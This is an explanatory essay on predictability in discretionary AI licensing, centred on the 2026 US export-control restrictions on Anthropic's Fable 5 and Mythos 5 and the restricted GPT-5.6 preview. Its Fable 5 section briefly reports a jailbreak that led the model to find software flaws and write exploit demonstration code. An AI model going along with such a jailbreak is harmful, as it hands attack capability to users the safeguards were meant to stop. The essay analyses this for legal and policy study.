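# Predictability of discretionary licensing decisions and settlements for AI developers

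## What licensing, discretion and settlement mean for AI developers

Regulation is predictable to the degree that a company can foresee what an authority will allow, forbid or punish. Predictability is an old subject in administrative law, the law on how government agencies act. It now concerns artificial intelligence because governments have started to decide, company by company, which AI models may go on the market and on what terms. These decisions apply to frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Considering one company at a time lets an official fit the decision to the model, but the company may have spent a year and a great deal of money on that model before it learns what the official thinks.

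Much of the debate about discretionary licensing decisions and settlements is about how consistent they can become, and whether they bind the authority as firmly as they bind the company. The debate uses a few legal terms whose meanings differ somewhat from their everyday ones. A small charter airline can illustrate most of them.

### Licenses and license conditions

US federal law uses "license" much more broadly than everyday speech, where it means a card or a certificate. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets how federal agencies must act and how courts review them, defines a license to include any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission" (section 551(8) of title 5, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*). If a company may not lawfully do something until an official permits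 it, the permission is a license, whatever the document is called. The charter airline, for example, may not carry paying passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued it a certificate.

In the same statute, "licensing" covers every stage of a license, from grant and renewal to suspension and revocation, and includes "conditioning". An agency is therefore also licensing when it adds a duty to an existing license. Such a duty is a license condition, and breaching it can lead to a fine, suspension or revocation. For example, the airline's certificate might limit the airline to two types of aircraft, and flying a third type would put the certificate at risk.

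The APA's list of sanctions includes the "requirement" of a license, along with fines and revocations. On that wording, an agency imposes a sanction when it tells a single company that it now needs a license for something it used to do freely, even if no one has yet considered whether to grant the license.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into acquiring hardware, training and deployment. A legislature could require a license at any of these stages or a single license for all of them. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The conditions he proposes include secure facilities, regular tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring after release. A developer refused a license before deployment loses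 more than one refused before training, because it has already built the model.

### Discretion, adjudication and rulemaking

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. An FAA inspector who finds that an airline skipped a maintenance check may be legally free to issue a warning, propose a fine or seek a suspension. Statutes set limits on discretion and courts enforce them, but within those limits two honest inspectors can reach different results on the same facts.

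Agencies exercise discretion through two kinds of procedure. Adjudication decides one party's case, as when the FAA suspends an airline's certificate. Rulemaking produces a general rule for future cases, as when the FAA sets minimum rest hours for the pilots of every airline. The APA defines adjudication as the process for formulating an "order", and it expressly includes licensing in its definition of an order. A federal licensing decision is therefore an adjudication even if there was no hearing or anything else resembling a trial. The distinction is good enough for AI developers, though it is not perfectly clean, because the Act's definition of a rule also covers statements of "particular applicability", including the approval of future rates or prices for a single firm. An agency that makes a rule gives every company the standard before it acts, whereas an agency that proceeds by adjudication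 can announce the standard while applying it to the first company whose case it decides.

The APA governs only federal agencies. State offices and foreign regulators may use the same words, but they follow their own procedural law.

### Penalties, settlements and the two directions of binding

A civil penalty is money a company pays the state for breaking a legal duty, without a criminal conviction. The airline might pay one for flying an aircraft that was overdue for inspection. Some agencies can impose these penalties themselves after a hearing, while others must ask a court to do so.

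Many disputes with an agency end in a settlement, without a contested decision. For example, an airline might pay half the proposed penalty and hire a second mechanic, and the FAA would drop the case. Because nobody rules on the disputed point, other airlines learn what the case cost but little about what the rule required. If the agency or a court issues the agreed terms as an order, the settlement becomes a consent order, and breaching it is itself punishable. An airline that dismissed the second mechanic would then have violated an order, and the FAA would not need to prove the original maintenance failure. An undertaking is a company's promise to an authority, such as an airline's letter pledging to replace its oldest aircraft, and it may or may not be legally enforceable.

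When lawyers call one of these outcomes binding, they may mean that the developer must obey it or face a penalty or the loss of a license. They may also mean that the agency must keep to its decision, so it cannot reopen the same dispute or add a duty that the company never accepted. Some agreements bind only one side, and some bind neither. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

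New York's frontier AI statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, lets both developers and the state make commitments that bind them. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill that rewrote the Act, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework of its own design and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it does not. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The responsible state office, for its part, may designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to New York's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does so, then counts as compliant with the state's reporting duty. The state is bound by this designation until the federal standard ceases to meet the bill's criteria, which developers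 can read in advance, and the office must then withdraw it.

### Three senses of predictability

People who ask for predictable regulation may want to know the standard in advance, like cases to be treated alike, or decisions not to change once they are made.

Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Under a hypothetical agency's published criterion, a developer whose model solves more than half of a named set of hacking tasks gets a license only on condition that it withholds the hacking functions from the general public. Larkspur's model solves 60 percent, so Larkspur receives a license with that condition. The same month, the agency licenses a rival's model with the same score and safeguards but attaches no condition. Three months later, with no new evidence, it suspends Larkspur's license. The licensing decision was predictable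 only in the first sense, because Larkspur knew the standard in advance and could plan for it.

Suppose instead that the agency has published nothing, but it puts the same condition on Larkspur and its rival, then suspends both licenses three months later. The agency has treated like cases alike, but neither company could have known the standard or relied on the result. Or suppose that the agency, again without publishing any criterion, imposes the condition on Larkspur alone and then leaves its license undisturbed for the full term. Larkspur has stability, but it had no warning and can fairly complain that its rival was spared the condition.

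Each sense also has its own difficulty. A published standard may be too vague to help. Larkspur could read a statute that forbids "unreasonable risk" and still be unable to foresee the outcome. Equal treatment requires some agreement on what makes two cases alike, and two models with the same score may have different safeguards or customers. There are also very few frontier developers, so an official will often have no earlier case similar enough to compare. The value of stability depends on the facts staying the same. If Larkspur's model turned out to be far more capable than the tests had indicated, few people would want the agency to leave the license unchanged.

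### Who can license, fine or halt a frontier developer in December 2026

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to get a license before it trains or releases a model. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and notes that the bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory audits, evaluations and shutdown mechanisms have not become law. That was still the case at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI developers. AP found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

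The states have gone further, mainly by imposing duties rather than granting permissions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from the start of 2027. It also requires independent compliance audits, which Tam says will begin in 2028.

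New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a license. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs.

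The filing requirement is a license in form, since the activity is unlawful without the filing and "registration" is on the APA's list, even if the APA does not govern a state office. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the section gives the office no stated ground for refusing a complete one, so officials have almost no discretion over who may operate. Their discretion lies in enforcement, which the Act divides between the office and the attorney general. The office, known as DIGIT and housed in the Department of Financial Services, can levy a daily penalty for a missing or false filing after notice and a hearing. The attorney general can sue over the more serious failures for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, with the amount depending on the severity of the violation.

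Neither power allows New York to block a release because a model looks dangerous. It is not yet clear how the state will use its powers. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal attempts to override these laws, including this order, are not based on any statute. Developers therefore have to prepare for state duties that are valid today but that federal lawyers are trying to remove.

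The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these states. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a provider of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. The Act does not require providers to seek approval before releasing such a model.

One of the two ways US federal officials can hold back a model is to ask the company. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework for such models a de facto licensing system. That label fits only loosely, because a company that can lawfully decline a review does not need permission to release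 its model, even if declining might be unwise. More importantly for predictability, Conner also observes that in mid-October the administration had still not released the framework and it was unclear which models it covered. Developers outside the discussions therefore could not know what standard applied.

The second route is to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that these powers could not support a comprehensive licensing regime, though several could support parts of one. The authority it ranks first is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President demand information from companies and direct some of their production. When the memorandum was written, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so its use now depends on renewal.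 The memorandum also lists the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Of these, only export control already works by license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists more than 3,000 items that companies need its permission to export, at least to certain countries. Under its regulations, software and data can count as items, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A control on a model could therefore apply to a developer's own foreign engineers as well as its customers abroad. The rules generally don't cover software that a company has published without restriction.

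The Bureau can also send a single company a letter, which lawyers call an is-informed letter, saying that a particular action needs a license. The letter would count as a sanction under the APA because it requires a license, and the Bureau can send it without having published any criterion for AI models. Whether a court could review the letter under the APA is a separate question. In June 2026 federal officials used older powers of this sort to require a license for two frontier models.

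## How the US government restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the administration required that license, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which announced a voluntary process for reviewing the same kind of model. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design the voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together.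 The public might wait longer than 30 days, since these partners would get the model early.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This wording does not prohibit such a requirement under other legal authority, although a White House official later cited the order as a bar on any such requirement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Section 5 preserves whatever authority a department already has by law, and the Commerce Department already had authority over export control. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government, so it did not guarantee developers that they would need no license.

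### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before the launch, US officials were among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the government had also approved the deployment, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from one anonymous person close to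 the company, who spoke to Reuters.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

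Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

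Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), though Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. The license requirement was for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic reported that in later tests every model it tried, even its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. A company's tests of its own product deserve some caution, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives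 and experts also signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted officials to do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, and said that this action did not meet that standard.

### The two legal grounds

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to US exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, requiring licenses for dealings with particular parties in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department does not publish these letters, but public restrictions often follow them. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it applied to every foreign person in the world.

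The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license for any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in countries such as China and Russia.

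Either ground required the department to treat an AI model as an item that export law covers, and a customer's use of the model as an export. Mayer Brown called both steps novel.

The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training. A January 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only weights. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick identified no item for which the Claude models were necessary. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed.

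The second step is harder to reconcile with the department's past statements. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers from a server, and the weights stay on that server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies across the industry relied on them. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority, but legislators sometimes write a bill only to settle a doubt, so the opinions are better evidence. A developer that looked up the law on 11 June would have concluded that it could serve foreign customers over the internet without a license.

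The license requirement's geographic reach was also new. The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but the license requirement applied worldwide, covering Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports on the models' offensive abilities give the diversion risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide requirement. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's statutory authority.

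The letter may still have been lawful, since a power can be valid even if nobody has used it before. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Several of their twelve questions concerned predictability more directly. They asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily before the letter, and what criteria the department would use to restore access.

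### The government's account

According to the copy of the letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the type of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it.

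The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes officials as saying that Amazon had raised its concern about the jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. If that is accurate, Anthropic had some warning of a problem, but not of a possible license requirement.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave the fullest public defense of the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Imposing a license requirement can therefore involve fewer officials than granting the license.

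His answer fits the military-intelligence ground, because that part of the regulations provides for "is informed" letters. It is weaker on the emerging-technology ground, which the four House members had said requires consultation with other agencies.

Kessler declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Anthropic has written that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable. The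 government has not published an assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk it found.

Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases but did not accept that more regulation "equates to more national security".

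### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after 12 June. According to Fortune (2026), US officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic knew the general aim but had no published test to pass. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that this blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one.

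Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter, dated 26 June. He wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organizations named in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios, which saw the letter, reported that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, therefore became available again first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who would use it.

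On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models in a third letter, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick gave Anthropic's undertakings as the reason. In the wording that Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* took from Reuters, the company had agreed to:

- proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models;
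- work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day, describing them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It will give designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the model and its safeguards before broad release. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also set up teams for joint research, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing, and work with officials and competitors toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

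The two documents only partly overlap. Early access and the industry standard could both count as working "on protocols and standards". The computing power for government research has no obvious counterpart in Lutnick's three points, so it is unclear whether he would consider a failure to provide it a breach. Anthropic's version gives no figures for how early the "early access" must be or how quickly the company must report a jailbreak. According to Spencer Fane, the specific terms of the commitments in Lutnick's letter remain undisclosed. It is uncertain whether either side could enforce them in court.

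In the letter's last paragraph, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic can influence whether it meets its commitments, but circumstances could change because of events outside its control, such as another developer's release or a new assessment by an intelligence agency. Spencer Fane adds that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

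The episode did not settle when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify government action. Anthropic acknowledged that neither developers nor governments have an agreed standard and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort an attack would then need, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right, the June finding would have scored low on the first criterion. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to adopt a scale written by the companies it would apply to, but a published scale would at least let a developer estimate how the government would react before releasing a model.

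### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request, not a letter, from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that capable. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

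The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was milder, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Telling officials who the customers are is much less of a burden than needing their consent. Yet even if officials approved each customer, no order made it unlawful for OpenAI to add another without asking, so this was not a license in the strict sense.

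OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and that night OpenAI said it would launch the model on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided on timing and scope.

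This may well be correct as a statement of law, but OpenAI had agreed to the preview while Fable 5 was still offline under the letter of 12 June. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer hearing that would have good reason to think that refusing the next request could lead to restrictions.

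### How the two cases differed

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of a jailbreak, within three days of release | "Mythos-like" capability, before release |
| Instrument | Is-informed letter, backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Notice | About 90 minutes to comply (Spencer Fane); immediate effect (Anthropic) | Talks with officials had begun before 12 June (Axios) |
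| Stated standard | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no published technical threshold | None published |
| Duration | 18 days from the first letter to full withdrawal | 13 days from the preview to the announced launch date |
| Exit terms | Undertakings, with a right to reimpose the requirement | None published; the White House denied giving clearance |

The models were probably close in the ability that worried officials. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on one test of exploiting software flaws. If capability was the standard, consistent officials would have restricted both companies similarly. The delays were similar in length, but only Anthropic had to withdraw a product from its customers under threat of prosecution.

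The government may have treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently for innocent reasons. Anthropic's model was already in public use when officials learned of the jailbreak, whereas OpenAI could postpone a launch. Officials also believed that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. A less innocent explanation is that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling the company out. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while the tests and the threshold remain secret.

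### The framework after August

The executive order was supposed to replace this improvisation with a standing process, but officials extended their role in choosing customers before the framework was ready. By mid-July, the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on CNBC's two anonymous sources. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

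The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August, but an official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

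OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. The criteria for covered models and the method of testing them were to go only to developers and researchers who needed them to build their systems. An official told Axios that even unclassified material would not necessarily become public. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed description of a hacking test could help people build a model that passes unnoticed. The case for withholding the deadlines, the right of reply or the name of the deciding official seems weaker.

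Customers, investors and courts, like the developers outside the discussions, have no text to compare a decision with. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner was also asking whether the document prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments, as Anthropic had done with the UK's AI Security Institute before launching Fable 5.

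The accord that six technology companies signed with the president on 29 September is public but does not supply the missing criteria. It calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal oversight team, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. An executive order of the same date gave the government until 28 November to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", the term that agencies are now to use instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

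## The case for deciding each matter on its facts

A government that decides cases one at a time does not have to predict every problem before it happens. Supporters of discretion think this matters most for a technology that changes quickly, because officials may not know what to forbid until they have seen a model in use. US administrative law has accepted a version of this argument since 1947, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*

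### Problems that no rule foresaw

The case concerned the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company that needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. While the SEC was reviewing the plans, sixteen officers and directors bought about 7.5 percent of the company's preferred stock on the open market, expecting to convert it into shares of the new company. No rule forbade the purchases, and the SEC accepted that the managers had acted honestly. It still refused to let them profit, because managers who buy stock during a reorganization have a reason to keep its price low. The SEC made them surrender the stock at cost plus interest.

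The SEC first relied on court precedents about the duties of company officers. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 1943 because the precedents did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result for new reasons, based on its governing statute and its own experience, and the Court upheld it. Justice Murphy wrote that forcing the SEC to approve the deal and save its objection for a future rule would "stultify the administrative process". An agency has to answer an application whether or not a rule exists.

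Murphy wrote that an agency needs the freedom to decide case by case when it faces a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, when it has too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule, or when a problem varies too much for any general rule to cover. The SEC had declined to adopt a rule limiting managers to recovering what they had paid for their stock, because in another reorganization that amount could be more than the stock was worth.

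Frontier models fit this description fairly well. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that developers cannot readily predict a model's capabilities before they build it and may not know them all afterwards. Legislators therefore tend to regulate by a proxy, usually the amount of computing power used in training. This proxy becomes less accurate as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power.

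SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to write a fixed rule that covers every dangerous model. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The final definition could have missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem by combining a rule with discretion. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to belong in the strictest category, and the European Commission can add a smaller model by individual decision if its capabilities are equivalent.

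*Chenery* supports discretion with reservations. Murphy wrote that agencies should fill gaps in a statute with general rules "as much as possible". He also required them to weigh the harm of applying a new standard retroactively against the harm of allowing the conduct. The managers lost a profit, whereas a developer that cannot sell a finished model may lose most of what it spent on training. The SEC was also answering an application, while the Commerce Department opened the Fable 5 matter on its own initiative. Murphy's argument therefore gives clearer support for deciding a license application without a rule than for imposing a new license requirement by letter.

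Justice Jackson dissented, mocking the Court for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the SEC had never dealt with. More seriously, he objected that the SEC could take one manager's stock and overlook another's, and nobody outside would know why. This objection grows stronger with each case an agency decides. An agency can plausibly say it did not foresee the first dangerous jailbreak it handles, but by the fifth it should be able to write down the criteria it applies.

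Only four justices supported Murphy's opinion, though a fifth agreed with the result. Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read far too much into the opinion, and that agencies should face a presumption against making law through individual cases. They acknowledge that the conventional reading is the opposite. An agency can therefore still rely on *Chenery*, though a future court might narrow it.

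### Risks that appear after release

Another reason for federal officials to keep their options open is that a model's risks may appear only after people start using it. Officials have acted on this argument more than they have stated it. They came closest to stating it publicly in Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances change. His first letter was about foreign military intelligence. It was easy to foresee that spies would want a model that is good at hacking, but much harder to foresee whether this model's safeguards would hold.

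The history of Fable 5 supports the officials on this point. Testers found no universal way around its safeguards before the launch, according to the company's statement in The Insider's Russian report, *Власти США потребовали от Anthropic закрыть иностранцам доступ к двум ИИ-моделям*. Yet within three days of the launch, the government had learned of a partial jailbreak. A rule permitting the release of any model that passed those tests would have allowed Fable 5, and officials would have needed some other power to respond.

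A public consultation on a new rule would take months, and waiting that long could also be dangerous. Experts cited in Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, warned that in the wrong hands the Mythos models could greatly speed up sophisticated attacks, especially on banks and other industries that run on decades-old systems.

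Regulators can decide each matter on its facts and still publish criteria. For example, a regulator could announce in advance that a developer must fix any jailbreak above a stated severity within 72 hours or suspend the model. Because some jailbreaks are discovered late, officials have good reason to keep the power to reopen a decision, but much less reason not to say when they will use it. They would still need some discretion to judge how severe a new kind of jailbreak is.

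Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. It said the same standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new releases (Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*). Officials could reply that they were judging one model and setting no standard for the industry, but they would then be giving up on treating like cases alike, since another developer might keep a model with the same flaw on the market.

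### Principles first, rules later

A regulator can avoid some of this unpredictability without writing detailed rules at the start. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments first require frontier developers to follow high-level principles, such as that their systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how each developer complies, while the government urgently builds up expertise. The requirements would become more specific over time. For example, a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol.

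Larkspur, the hypothetical developer with a model that is good at hacking, would first have a duty to keep its model secure. It would choose its own safeguards and explain them to the regulator. The regulator might find them inadequate and ask for a stronger filter on hacking requests. After seeing which filters worked at several companies, the regulator could make the best method a rule. Developers would have done much of the early experimenting, and the regulator would not have written a poor method into law.

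Schuett and colleagues allow for a mix of principles and rules, with some requirements set as rules from the outset. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is a plausible candidate, because a regulator can set a deadline without knowing much about how a model works.

Their proposal depends on seven assumptions, which they state openly:

- Frontier risks are poorly understood and change rapidly.
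- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

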